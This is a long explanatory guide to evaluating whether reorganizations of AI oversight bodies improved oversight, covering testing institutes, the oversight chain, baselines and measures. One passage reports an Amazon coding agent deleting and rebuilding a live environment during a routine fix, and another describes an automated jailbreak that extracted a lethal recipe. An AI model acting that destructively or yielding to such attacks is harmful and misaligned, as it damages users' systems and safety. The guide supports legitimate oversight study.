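# How to tell whether reorganizing an AI oversight body improved oversight

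## What AI oversight bodies do and what a reorganization changes

An AI oversight body is a unit inside a government or company whose job is to find out what AI systems can do and what risks they pose, and to get problems corrected. Nearly all such bodies are only a few years old, but governments and companies have already renamed, merged, moved or broken up several of them. A reorganization is a change to a body's name, mandate, location, reporting line, boundaries or existence. A new law or a bigger budget is not a reorganization on its own, but it often comes at about the same time as one, which makes it hard to tell which had an effect. The people who announce a reorganization usually present it as an improvement, and judging that claim requires some knowledge of how these bodies work.

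### The kinds of body

Researchers at government testing institutes examine AI models, often before the public can use them. Britain's institute opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and is now the AI Security Institute. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) lists it as the world's first government-backed AI safety body. In one test described in the New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), testers asked an AI system how to make a lethal mixture, and it refused. They then ran an algorithm that sent it thousands of automated prompts until it produced a list of materials and a recipe. Besides simulated attacks like this one (red-teaming), the institute runs automated question sets and trials that measure whether novices do better at a harmful task with AI help. The institute says that its results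 are not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorses a model as safe.

The American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The mission list on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* covers voluntary agreements with developers, evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, and guidelines, but it includes no power to order a company to do anything.

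The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, alone enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the office's powers build on one another. The office first demands information. If the answers fall short, or if its scientific panel raises an alert, it can evaluate the model and require access, including to source code. A company that refuses faces a fine. Since 2 August 2026, the office has also been able to require a developer to reduce a risk, fine it up to 3% of its global annual turnover, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The Commission says it prefers to start with informal technical dialogue with companies, so the formal powers may matter mostly as a threat.

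Safety teams inside companies have the closest access to the models and can examine them during training, but they work for the company whose product they may need to delay. OpenAI's Preparedness team was one such team, responsible for assessing whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designing ways to contain them. A committee of the board of directors may oversee these teams. Its members run no tests and rely on information from staff, but they may have the authority to stop a release. OpenAI's board gave its safety committee that authority in 2024.

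### The oversight chain

Any of these bodies can make a difference only if someone gets access to the system, detects a problem, judges how serious it is, acts on that judgement, and sees the problem corrected, in that order. OpenAI's handling of its Astra model in the summer of 2026 went through all five steps.

Access was easy because OpenAI's staff were testing their own company's model. Detection came in early August, when internal evaluations showed a jump in the model's hacking ability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company made its judgement on 6 August, concluding that it could not rule out the "Critical" level of its Preparedness Framework, the rules it first published in 2023 for what to do as dangerous capabilities emerge. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown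 flaws, of every severity, in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from only a high-level goal.

OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and delayed parts of the model's development and release, before it had confirmed the model's Critical rating. It kept testing in the meantime. Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark of exploit-writing, but the company worried that the model might have seen the answers in training. So it built a new set of 20 recently disclosed flaws, on which Astra did far better than the previous model. By 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company had confirmed the Critical rating. To correct the problem, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards, ran new tests of them, and limited who could use the most advanced hacking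 functions. In tests where people or programs try to trick the model into forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for its predecessor. These are the company's figures about its own product, and the 8.5% of requests that got through show that the correction was partial. Later that month OpenAI also decided against releasing a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

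This chain could have broken at several points. If the evaluators had seen only a version of Astra that refused hacking requests, they could not have told whether it was unable to hack or was only refusing to. This is why developers often give the US centre models with reduced or removed safeguards. If the evaluators had found the ability but rated it one level too low, the strictest controls would not have applied. If they had rated it correctly but no one had listened, the release would have gone ahead anyway.

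A little arithmetic shows how hard one weak link pulls on the rest. Suppose each step succeeds nine times in ten, given that the steps before it succeeded. The body then gets 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 59%, of problems corrected. If managers start to act on only two warnings in ten, the figure drops to 13%. Perfect detection would then lift it only to about 15%. A reorganization that improves the strongest link can therefore be a real improvement to that link and do almost nothing for oversight. (Real chains have some bypasses. The AI Office, for instance, offers a secure tool through which people who work with AI providers can report violations, as described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.)

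Pre-release testing cannot detect every problem, however extensive it is. Drawing on 14 expert interviews, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) found in *Signals in the Noise* that safety practice concentrates on laboratory evaluation before deployment and leaves a gap once systems are in use at real institutions. Their example is an Amazon coding agent that was given a routine bug fix in December 2025 and deleted and rebuilt the live environment, causing a 13-hour outage.

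Different kinds of oversight body control different steps in the process. A testing institute can detect a flaw, but the developer has to fix it. This can work well as long as the developer is willing. In 2025 the US centre's testers found two security flaws in an OpenAI product, and the company fixed them within one business day, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The AI Office can compel both access and action. A company team has the best access but usually leaves the decision to someone more senior.

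### Types of reorganization

Most reorganizations fall into seven types, and they often combine two or three. For each type, the table gives one link that it could plausibly strengthen and one that it could weaken. Only evidence from a given case can show which effect dominates.

| Change | Could strengthen | Could weaken |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming | Access, if developers take the new name more seriously | Detection, if specialists leave because their field has vanished from the title |
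| New mandate | Detection of the risks it adds | Detection of the risks it drops or crowds out |
| Merger | Action, because findings reach the people who build the system | Judgement, if one manager answers for both safety and delivery |
| Split | Judgement, if it separates policing an industry from promoting it | Detection, if each half keeps its information to itself |
| Relocation | Action, through closeness to decision-makers | Detection, if experts do not make the move |
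| New reporting line | Action, if the new superior has more power | Judgement, if the new superior has a stake in the answer |
| Dissolution, with tasks spread among other teams | Correction, because the analysts sit beside the engineers | Judgement, because nobody sees all the risks together |

The change to the US centre, which was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until 2026, was almost purely a renaming. The mission sentence on NIST's current page matches the earlier one, which still appears in Purdue University's *National Institute of Standards and Technology*, except for the centre's name and the use of "SI" in place of "AI". The new name did not reflect a view about the centre in particular, since the whole federal government adopted "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence'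 means for the Pentagon*. Britain's renaming in early 2025, by contrast, came with a new mandate, which the OECD describes as a broadening to include AI-enabled cyber threats and hostile uses of AI.

The US centre's reporting line is a separate matter from its name. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that in October 2026 the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. A White House official cited trouble coordinating with the Commerce Department. A month later, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press account, from two former officials, that the administration had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry.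 Supporters expect more prominence and perhaps more money for the centre, which receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Both could be right, because the centre could gain prominence and money even if political staff interfered with its findings.

*OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI merged safety with research under a new vice-president in July 2026, as its head of safety left. The Financial Times then reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of that month and given the team's subjects to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denies disbanding the team and says that the leaders for each risk area all report to its head of safety. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) sets out the arguments for both structures.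 Embedding analysts puts their work next to the engineering, whereas colleagues can file warnings with a central team and forget them. But a central team is clearly responsible for the decision, and regulators, reporters and its own staff can point to that responsibility afterwards. The argument for embedding is mostly about correction and the argument for a central team is mostly about judgement, so evidence on one does not settle the other.

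### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

Evaluators of public programmes distinguish between inputs, outputs and outcomes. An AI oversight body's inputs are what it receives, such as money, staff and access to models. Its outputs are what it produces, such as tests, reports and orders. Outcomes are the resulting changes in the world, such as a developer fixing a dangerous flaw before anyone exploits it.

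Published figures about AI oversight mostly measure outputs. By May 2026 the US centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The announcement also mentions "voluntary product improvements" but doesn't say how many. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* credits the British institute with 22 models evaluated, 1.8 million attempts to break safeguards or perform illicit tasks, and more than 62,000 harmful behaviours identified, but only two detailed evaluations published. The 62,000 figure is a poor measure of outcomes because it depends heavily on the number of attempts. At roughly one harmful behaviour for every 29 attempts, doubling the attempts would find about twice as many, even if the testing were no better and the models no safer.

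Whether the US centre's publication output fell depends on which documents one counts. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the centre had stopped publishing its research, including its public reports on how safely particular systems performed. But NIST has draft guidance from the centre open for public comment until February 2027.

Even with a good measure, such as the number of serious flaws a body finds and gets fixed each year, judging a reorganization requires a baseline, which is the measure's value over a long enough period beforehand to show how much it normally varies. If a body got 9, 15, 11 and 13 flaws fixed in the four years before a reorganization, 14 in the year after would not be unusual.

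If the count then rises from that average of 12 to 20, the increase is 8, but the effect of the reorganization could be much smaller. Perhaps developers released 50% more models that year, so the old body, working exactly as before, would have reached 18. That 18 is the counterfactual, the value the measure would have had without the reorganization. The effect is then 20 minus 18, or 2. The increase in new models is a confounder, something else that changed at about the same time and could explain the result. Nobody can observe a counterfactual, so it has to be estimated, and most of the difficulty in judging reorganizations comes from that.

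Restructuring a body, making it busier and improving oversight are therefore three different things. An organization chart can establish that the body was restructured. Showing that it is busier requires a count of its outputs and a baseline. Showing that oversight improved requires evidence of outcomes and of what would have happened without the reorganization. Oversight can improve even if the body is no busier. For example, an institute that spends three months on a single model and finds the flaw everyone else missed will have a low output count for the year.

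Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's slowdown in the Astra case happened because of the reorganization or in spite of it. The slowdown came in August 2026, days after the reported end of the Preparedness team. A defender of the change could cite the slowdown as proof that the new arrangement works. A critic could reply that the framework dates from 2023 and that the old team might have raised the alarm sooner. The Next Web notes that the sequence does not prove a connection, and that OpenAI has not said who made the August decision. Outsiders also don't know how the old team would have handled the same test results.

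## Recording what changed and what it was meant to achieve

The first step in judging a reorganization is to record how the oversight body worked before and after it, and what the people who ordered it said it was meant to achieve. Without this record, an evaluator has nothing to judge the results against. The work is mostly clerical, and governments often skip it.

### The before-and-after record

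The record has eight items. The evaluator fills in each one for a date before the reorganization and a date after it.

| Item | What to write down | How a change can escape notice |
|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate | The exact wording that sets the body's tasks | "May" replaces "must" |
| Powers | What the body can compel, and from whom | The power survives, but using it now takes a minister's approval |
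| Budget | Money for the body's own work, after inflation | The total rises because the body took over another unit's work |
| Staff and departures | Filled posts in each specialty, and who left | Generalists take specialists' places and the headcount stays level |
| Reporting line | Who can dismiss the head, and who sees findings first | Staff start reporting informally to someone else |
| Access to models | Which models, how long before release, with which safeguards off | The agreements stay in force but testing time shrinks |
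| Duty to publish | What the body must publish, by when, and who can block it | Reports keep appearing but no longer name the systems tested |
| Tasks | Every task, who does it, and its latest product | A task no longer has anyone responsible for it |

The "before" date should fall ahead of the first rumours, since people can start leaving well before the official change. Research by the Institute for Government, a London think tank, found that decisions to scrap British public bodies often leaked before managers had told the staff (described in Dunton, 2023, *'Disruptive and damaging to morale'*). The "after" column needs filling in twice, once within a few months and again after two years or more. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for the UK Parliament, reported in *Reorganising central government* (2010) that a large reorganization can take that long to complete and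 start showing benefits.

An organization chart is a poor guide to staffing because the posts on it may be vacant. When Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission replaced three older commissions in October 2007, it was 140 people short and had filled only 10 of its 25 director posts. It later hired seven former employees of the old commissions as consultants for £0.3 million, after they had received £0.6 million in severance pay.

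Budgets from before and after a reorganization need adjusting before they are compared. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, was formed in 2003 by merging five regulators, and the accompanying law gave it new duties. The National Audit Office's *The creation of Ofcom* (2006) estimated that the five old bodies would have cost £139 million in 2004-05, after allowing for inflation, £3 million of new duties, and £8 million of tax that three of the five had been able to recover. Ofcom spent about 13% less. Without the adjustments, the saving would have looked smaller.

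For a testing body, the reporting line may be the most sensitive item to record. The National Audit Office's *Assessing business cases for changes to arm's length bodies* (2011), a memorandum for a parliamentary committee, lists three reasons the government accepted for keeping a body independent of ministers. One is that "facts need to be transparently determined", which fits an AI testing institute well. The evaluator should therefore record the new boss's title and also find out who can delay or edit a finding before it is released.

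Outsiders sometimes can't fill in the "after" column for weeks. Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Andy Burnham, the UK prime minister, merged the technology department, which housed the AI Security Institute, with the business department and moved digital policy to the culture department. About two weeks later, the chair of the House of Commons science committee was still asking where the technology department's teams had gone. Media outlets had reported an answer, but ministers had not confirmed it, according to Civil Service World's *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (2026). Ministers wrote to the committee on 8 September.

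The committee's page, *Machinery of government changes* (UK Parliament, 2026), includes that letter and the transcripts of three evidence sessions. Pages like it are often the best public source for this kind of record.

### A new name or a new way of working

If the two columns differ only in the body's title, the reorganization was a renaming. Any later improvement then probably came from something else, apart from any effect the name has on recruitment or developers' willingness to cooperate. The US centre's 2026 name change comes close to a pure renaming. The reported request that its officials also answer informally to a White House office would be a substantive change. It needs a separate, dated entry because the two changes had different causes and could have opposite effects.

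An oversight body's work can also change while its name stays the same. If a developer cuts an institute's testing time from four weeks to one, nobody announces it, but the institute will probably find fewer problems.

For each difference, the evaluator should name the step of the oversight chain (access, detection, judgement, action or correction), if any, that it could plausibly affect, and say how. For example, a new rule that the head of product must approve the testers' conclusions affects judgement, while a new logo affects none of the steps. It also helps to ask the people who deal with the body, such as the engineers who hand over models and the officials who read its reports, what they now do differently. If they can't think of anything, the reorganization has probably changed little beyond the organization chart. The National Audit Office warns in its current summary of lessons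 that structural changes often have no direct relationship with how well an organization delivers its services.

### Tasks that disappear

Tasks dropped without an announcement deserve the most attention, because ordinary performance figures don't reveal the loss. Suppose an institute tests for four kinds of risk, each with the same number of real problems, and finds 60% of the problems. After a merger, it quietly stops testing for one kind and moves those staff to the other three, where it now finds 70%. It can truthfully report that its detection rate, the share of real problems within its remit that it finds, rose from 60% to 70%, but across the original four kinds the rate fell to 52.5%.

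Public Health England is a real example of a body abolished without a plan for all its tasks. The health secretary announced its abolition during the coronavirus pandemic, mainly citing its handling of the outbreak. But before the pandemic, most of its budget had gone on improving the population's general health, and his speech promised only to "consult" on that work. Dunton reports that the think tank's researchers concluded there had been no clear plan for it when he made the decision.

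The Audit Commission oversaw the auditing of English local councils. When its research work passed to the National Audit Office, much of the evidence base behind it was lost. The Institute for Government notes that the government later had to rebuild functions it had disbanded with the commission.

Dropping a task can be the right decision. The National Audit Office's 2011 memorandum lists the ability to stop lower-priority work among the benefits that reorganizers commonly claim. Announcing that a task has been dropped lets others contest the decision or take the task on. Without an announcement, people may find out only when a harmful flaw appears that everyone assumed someone else was looking for.

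The evaluator uses the body's old annual reports, publications and job titles to list everything it did, then looks for who is now responsible for each task and what they last produced. The evaluator then marks each task as kept, moved, dropped or unknown. A long list of unknowns is worth publishing, and so is the finding that a task moved to a new team and has produced nothing for a year.

### Recovering the purpose

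The purpose of a reorganization may appear in the law behind it, an official impact assessment, the announcement, an internal business case or evidence to a committee. The evaluator should date each stated aim and give priority to those stated before the decision, since people tend to find more reasons afterwards. When the UK government merged two benefits agencies in 2008, officials wrote the business case a month after the decision and included a financial justification that the public announcement had not mentioned. Aims stated later should be recorded separately, because the people who wrote them may already have known which results looked good.

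Stated purposes are often too broad to test. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the official fact sheet on the July changes, opens with aims such as "rewire the state". One finance director told the National Audit Office's researchers in 2010 that "it was never made clear what the intended benefits were."

The 2011 memorandum asks for objectives "which can be tested at a future date", a reason the existing arrangements can't meet them, and a description of the evidence that would show success. A testable objective needs a measure, its present value, a target and a date. It also helps to write down a result that would count as failure, because if nobody can think of one, the objective is still too vague.

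Reorganizers often claim "better coordination", for example, and a White House official gave it as the reason for the reported plan to move staff out of the US centre. Almost any result would fit this aim as stated. More meetings could show better coordination, but so could fewer, since people who coordinate well may not need to meet.

A measurable goal starts with what currently goes wrong. In an invented example, testers finish a report on a dangerous capability, but the official who can act on it receives it only after another department has cleared it. The delay is the number of working days from the testers' signature to the official's receipt. For the last 12 reports, it ranged from 18 to 55 days, with a median of 30. A median of 15 would be a sensible target because it is shorter than any of those waits and so unlikely to occur by chance. The claim then becomes: "For reports that testers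 finish in the second year after the move, the median wait will be 15 working days or less, down from 30."

The claim is true if the median is 14 and false if it is 26, even if everyone involved feels that coordination has improved. If the claim is true, the reorganization still may not be the cause, since a new secure messaging system could have had the same effect. The wait could also have shrunk because officials stopped checking the reports, so the evaluator should add a condition, such as no rise in the share of reports needing correction after delivery.

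Naming the delay also makes simpler remedies easier to see. A rule that the other department must clear reports within ten days might achieve the same thing without moving anyone. Under the 2011 memorandum, reorganizers should consider "no structural change" as one of their options, which is easy to overlook when the aim is vague.

### How governments have handled this step

The National Audit Office's 2010 review provides the best evidence on how often governments set testable aims. The office searched press releases, annual reports and Cabinet Office publications and found 93 reorganizations of UK departments and their arm's-length bodies (public bodies that work at some distance from ministers) between May 2005 and June 2009. It surveyed the most affected organization in each of 51 cases, leaving out the other 42, which were mostly smaller, and studied five cases in more depth.

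The review estimates the gross cost of the 51 reorganizations at £780 million, or about £15 million each. Respondents reported £550 million of this, and the other £230 million came from a cost model, used where respondents had named an activity but given no figure. The review calls the total an underestimate, partly because it leaves out the work lost while new organizations got up to speed. The total also doesn't subtract any savings, so it can't show whether the reorganizations were worth the money.

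None of the six departments that answered the question had set measures for the benefits they expected, whereas 73% of arm's-length bodies had. Six is a small number, but the survey list contained only eight reorganizations of departments. A third of the departments that answered did not expect the benefits ever to exceed the costs. The arm's-length bodies were reporting on their own conduct, so 73% may be too high, and having a measure doesn't guarantee that it was a good one. The auditors concluded that nobody could demonstrate the reorganizations' value for money, and recommended, among other things, that reorganizers state their intended benefits in measurable terms.

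Ten years later the government merged the Foreign Office with the Department for International Development, which ran most of Britain's overseas aid. The aim was to unite diplomacy and development and increase the UK's impact abroad. The National Audit Office's *Progress with the merger of FCO and DFID* (2024) found that the merged department drafted a plan for tracking benefits but never carried it out. The department then produced a more developed plan, but didn't systematically collect the data to compare with a baseline, and later decided to stop monitoring.

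Its cost figures also changed. For 2021-22 it first disclosed £27.6 million, then gave the auditors a figure of £12.8 million that left out two computer systems. It argued that the old departments would have had to pay for those systems anyway. That is a reasonable argument, but it should have decided whether to include them before it started counting. The auditors estimated a minimum cost of £24.7 million over three years and found too little evidence to judge value for money.

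The department did have a precise target for structure. It wanted 95% of staff in merged teams and reported 97% by April 2021. That figure shows that the merger took place, but not whether British diplomacy or aid improved. Meanwhile, the department's expertise in development shrank, a risk it rated "severe". There were also signs of benefit, with staff in Uganda describing health, political and economic teams working together on an Ebola outbreak in 2022. In Yemen, some said the merger had made little difference because the teams had already worked closely together.

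Whether staff turnover appears to have risen at the merged department depends on the baseline. Turnover was 10% in 2022-23, compared with 7.3% at the Foreign Office and 11% at the development department in 2019-20. The fair comparison is with the combined rate for the two departments. Because the Foreign Office was larger, that rate must have been below the midpoint of 9.2%, so turnover rose. The auditors could not say how much of the strain on staff came from the merger, because the pandemic, several international crises and a large cut in the aid budget came at the same time.

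Evaluators can recover some of this information afterwards. Nobody had collected baseline data before the Ofcom merger either, so in 2006 the auditors took its aims from the government's impact assessment. In place of a baseline, they interviewed businesses, who rated Ofcom above its predecessors on five of eight points, and tracked consumer prices, which had fallen. Both were weak substitutes, because companies may like a regulator that asks less of them and prices were already falling before the merger. An evaluator who has to rely on similar evidence about an AI oversight body should report it as opinion or as a trend, not as an effect of the reorganization.

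### Asking for the aims in advance

Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), published a list of questions for judging reforms after a 2017 presidential order required a reorganization of the whole executive branch. The questions in GAO's *Government Reorganization* (2018) cover goals, the process of developing the reform, putting it into practice, and the workforce. Several apply directly to AI oversight bodies: whether the agency has set clear goals and outcome measures, what evidence it used to justify the change, whether it has arranged to collect the data it will need, and how it will keep services running in the meantime. GAO also asks which data the agency will monitor to ensure that staffing changes don't harm its mission. Monitoring those data could reveal early on that a task is no longer being done.

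GAO drew the list from its earlier work and from accepted good practice, and asked nine specialists to comment on it. It did not compare reforms that met the standards with reforms that didn't. Good answers therefore show that a reorganization has a sound plan and can be judged later, but not that it will work.

The Institute for Government's *Reshaping government* recommends that a prime minister should have to produce a business case setting out the reasons, costs and expected benefits before restructuring government, and that Parliament should vote on substantial restructures. It argues that rushed changes often achieve little beyond disruption and high costs, but it counts the creation of the Department for Work and Pensions in 2001 as a success because it met a clear need. *How to abolish a public body* (Dalton, Amos and Gill, 2023) similarly calls for a "proportionate" business case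 for abolitions.

A business case can be proportionate to the body being reorganized, so that ministers and executives can still move quickly when a repair is urgent. For a merger of large ministries, a thorough case is worth some delay, because the Institute for Government's *Creating and dismantling government departments* puts the direct cost of a new department at £15 million or more, with up to £34 million in lost productivity on top. The US testing centre's entire annual budget is smaller than either sum, so its business case could fit on two pages: the eight-item record, two or three testable claims, and the reason a smaller change would not do. Someone who knows why they are reorganizing the centre could write it in a few days.

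### When nobody stated a purpose

Some reorganizations have no stated aim, or have one that can't be tested. The evaluator should then judge the change by the body's mandate and tell readers so, for example: "The announcement and later testimony contain no testable aim, so this evaluation uses the body's mandate as it stood the day before the change." Otherwise, readers may assume that the reorganizers met or missed a standard they had chosen themselves.

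Guessing at hidden motives is a poor alternative. The think tank's researchers thought that ministers abolished Public Health England and the UK Border Agency partly to remove chief executives they no longer trusted. That may well be true, but replacing a chief executive does not show whether public health or border control improved.

If the reorganization also rewrote the mandate, the evaluator needs to assess the body against both versions. An evaluator who used only the new mandate wouldn't count it as a failure if the body missed a risk it no longer has to look for, while using only the old one would give the body no credit for new work. The simplest solution is to report the results under each mandate side by side.

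The same approach works for companies. OpenAI denies that it disbanded its Preparedness team, so it has given no testable aim for disbanding it. But the team's job was known, so an evaluator can ask who does each part of it now and whether they do it as well as the team did.

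## Choosing measures of better or worse oversight

A record of what changed shows where to look for an effect, but judging whether oversight got better or worse takes several measures, because a body can improve at one step of the oversight chain while it declines at another. The table gives two or three measures for each step, plus two for independence, which affects every step. Most of them are easy to define, but all of them can improve for reasons other than better oversight.

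| Step | Measure | Definition | Data source | Public? | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Major models tested | Share of major models that the body tests before release | Test log; list of releases | Releases yes, tests partly | A narrower definition of "major" raises it |
| Access | Days of access | Working days between a usable login and the release decision | Access logs; developers' reports | Sometimes | A harder model needs more days |
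| Access | Depth of access | Outputs only, some internals or all; safeguards on or off | Access agreements | Rarely | Testers may lack time to use what they get |
| Detection | Problems found | Distinct confirmed problems, by severity | Case files | Totals, sometimes | It rises when models get worse |
| Detection | Expert staff retained | Share of specialists still in post a year later | Personnel records | Partly | It ignores how good the replacements are |
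| Judgement | Ratings upheld | Share of severity ratings that a second reviewer matches without seeing the first | Sample of case files | No | Both reviewers may share a blind spot |
| Judgement | Ratings changed | Share of ratings that someone outside the test team alters after sign-off | Version history | No | Some changes correct real errors |
| Action | Recommendations adopted | Share that the recipient carries out within a set period | Follow-up log | Rarely | Easy recommendations raise it |
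| Action | Time to decision | Working days from the testers' signature to a decision | Case files | Rarely | A quick decision may be a careless one |
| Correction | Time to correction | Days from report to a fix that passes a retest | Case files; security notices | For some software flaws | Problems that nobody fixes drop out |
| Correction | Fixes that hold | Share of fixed problems that stay fixed in the next model | Retests | Rarely | Testers may retry only the old attack |
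| Independence | Findings published | Share of finished findings that the body publishes within 90 days | Internal list; publications | Publications only | Some findings should stay secret |
| Independence | Objections made | Times the body published or objected against its superiors' wishes | Minutes; testimony | Occasionally | Zero can mean harmony or fear |

### Measuring access

The share of models tested is a useful measure only if the right models are counted. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of them, and for only nine by the day of launch. Because the total is clear, someone could repeat the count in a year and compare the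 results. But the companies may have tested more models privately, so the share tested could be higher than the 3.6% with published results. With 857 releases from nine companies, the list also presumably includes many minor models. An evaluator needs to define which models count as major before counting, and use the same definition for the years before and after the reorganization.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that some outside testers get no time with a model before release, while others get more than 20 working days. The British institute and Apollo Research, a non-profit testing organization, each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. With more time, testers can design tests for that model, rerun them and fix the ones that break.

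Charnock and colleagues distinguish three depths of access to a model. With black-box access, testers send queries and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, and white-box access opens the whole model to testers and lets them retrain it. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access might be enough for a minor update, grey-box for a large jump in capability, and white-box for a step-change. An institute whose access agreements stay the same while models become much more capable therefore has less adequate access than before.

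Better access should help testers find dangers they would otherwise miss. It should also help them discard false alarms, such as a capability that looked dangerous in one faulty test. A body with better access could therefore report fewer problems than before, which is one reason not to judge it by the number it reports.

### Why a count of findings is ambiguous

The number of problems a body finds depends on three quantities:

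findings = flaws × share of models tested × chance of catching a flaw

Suppose the models released in one year contain 100 real flaws, including those nobody finds. The oversight body tests 40% of the models, and its testers catch half the flaws in the models they test, so they find 100 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 20. After a reorganization, the year's models contain 200 flaws. The body tests 30% of the models and its testers still catch half the flaws in them, so they find 200 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 30.

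The body can truthfully say in its annual report that its findings have risen by half. But the share of flaws it caught has fallen from 20% to 15%, and the number it missed has risen from 80 to 170.

The count can also fall when oversight improves. If developers build better models with only 50 flaws among them, and the body tests 60% of the models and catches 60% of the flaws in those, it finds 18 flaws, down from 20. But the share of flaws caught has risen from 20% to 36%.

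Publishing the share of models tested helps, but it isn't enough to show what share of all flaws the body catches. If the body tests 30% of models and finds 30 flaws, there could be 200 flaws in total and a 50% chance of catching each one in a tested model, in which case it catches 15% of all flaws. There could also be 125 flaws and an 80% chance, in which case it catches 24%, or 1,000 flaws and a 10% chance, in which case it catches 3%. To tell these cases apart, someone has to make a separate estimate of the chance of catching a flaw, for example by planting known problems and counting how many the testers find.

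The formula also assumes that flaws are spread evenly across models, but a sensible body tests the riskiest models first. Suppose the 30% of models it tests contain 60% of the 200 flaws, or 120, and it finds 60 of them. It has then caught 30% of all the flaws, twice the share the simple formula gives. The share caught therefore depends on which models the body skips as well as how many.

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose measures for companies that use AI systems to do AI research. They handle this problem by separating the oversight a company needs from the oversight it achieves, and they call the difference the oversight gap. In the example with 200 flaws, the gap widened partly because the body tested a smaller share of models and partly because the models got worse, which the body did not cause.

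One of their measures avoids raw counts. A company would record what proportion of its AI-written code and analyses turn out to have defects, and report the figure separately for work that got light review and work that got heavy review. If defects become more common in work that got the same amount of review, the need for oversight has probably grown. Chan and colleagues put this among the measures that take the most effort, because the company has to tag each piece of work and trace its defects afterwards. (Comparing light review with heavy review is riskier, since managers probably send the most doubtful work to heavy review.)

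Keeping expert staff helps with detection, but retention is an input and can't show that detection improved. It is useful because resignations show up within weeks, while a missed flaw may take years to surface. Chan and colleagues warn that a smaller headcount could reduce a company's capacity for oversight, but also note that AI tools could do some of the checking. A company with plenty of capacity may still skip the checks to save money. Retention is therefore best used as an early warning of where to look more closely.

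### From recommendation to correction

An oversight body can raise its adoption rate, the share of its recommendations that developers adopt, by asking for less. Suppose it makes 20 recommendations in the year before a reorganization, eight of them about serious problems, and developers adopt ten, including five of the serious ones. A year later it again makes 20, but only two concern serious problems, and developers adopt 16, including one of those two. The adoption rate has risen from 50% to 80%, but the number of serious recommendations adopted has fallen from five to one. Reporting adoption separately by severity would reveal this drop. It also matters who decides whether a recommendation was adopted, because a developer's letter accepting it is much weaker evidence than a retest.

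Average time to correction can fall even when fewer problems get fixed, because it leaves out problems that are still open. Suppose that before the change developers fixed ten out of ten problems, all within 60 days and in 30 days on average. Afterwards they fix six easy ones in an average of ten days, and the other four are still open after 200 days. The average time to correction falls from 30 days to ten. A better measure is the share of problems corrected within 60 days, with the open ones counted as failures. That share falls from 100% to 60%.

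### Independence

Independence matters most when a body wants to publish a finding or oppose a release and the people above it would rather it didn't. The before-and-after record should include whether the body has the right to do so even if they object. It is harder to measure whether the body uses that right, because one with no objections on record may agree with its superiors, or its staff may have learned not to object.

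Publication delays are more informative. If favourable reports come out 20 days after the testers sign them and unfavourable ones take 90, someone above the testers may be interfering, even if every report eventually appears. But unfavourable reports may also take longer because they more often contain dangerous details. The AI Security Institute says it can't release all its results because they often contain sensitive material. A fair comparison therefore has to be between reports of similar sensitivity, and an outsider would need someone with clearance to make it.

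Developers decide how much access most testing organizations outside government get, and access before launch rarely starts more than a few weeks ahead, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). A tester who publishes something unwelcome may worry about losing access to the next model. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators while questions remain about the field's independence and the state of its science. The number of outside tests could therefore rise without any increase in independent testing.

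Information about who can overrule whom inside a company is often missing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined twelve companies' published safety policies and found that most companies kept discretion over major steps such as pausing development, and that it was unclear who had the final decision or a veto. If a company merges its safety team into another department without settling who decides, outsiders can't tell whether the team gained or lost independence.

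### When the data are secret

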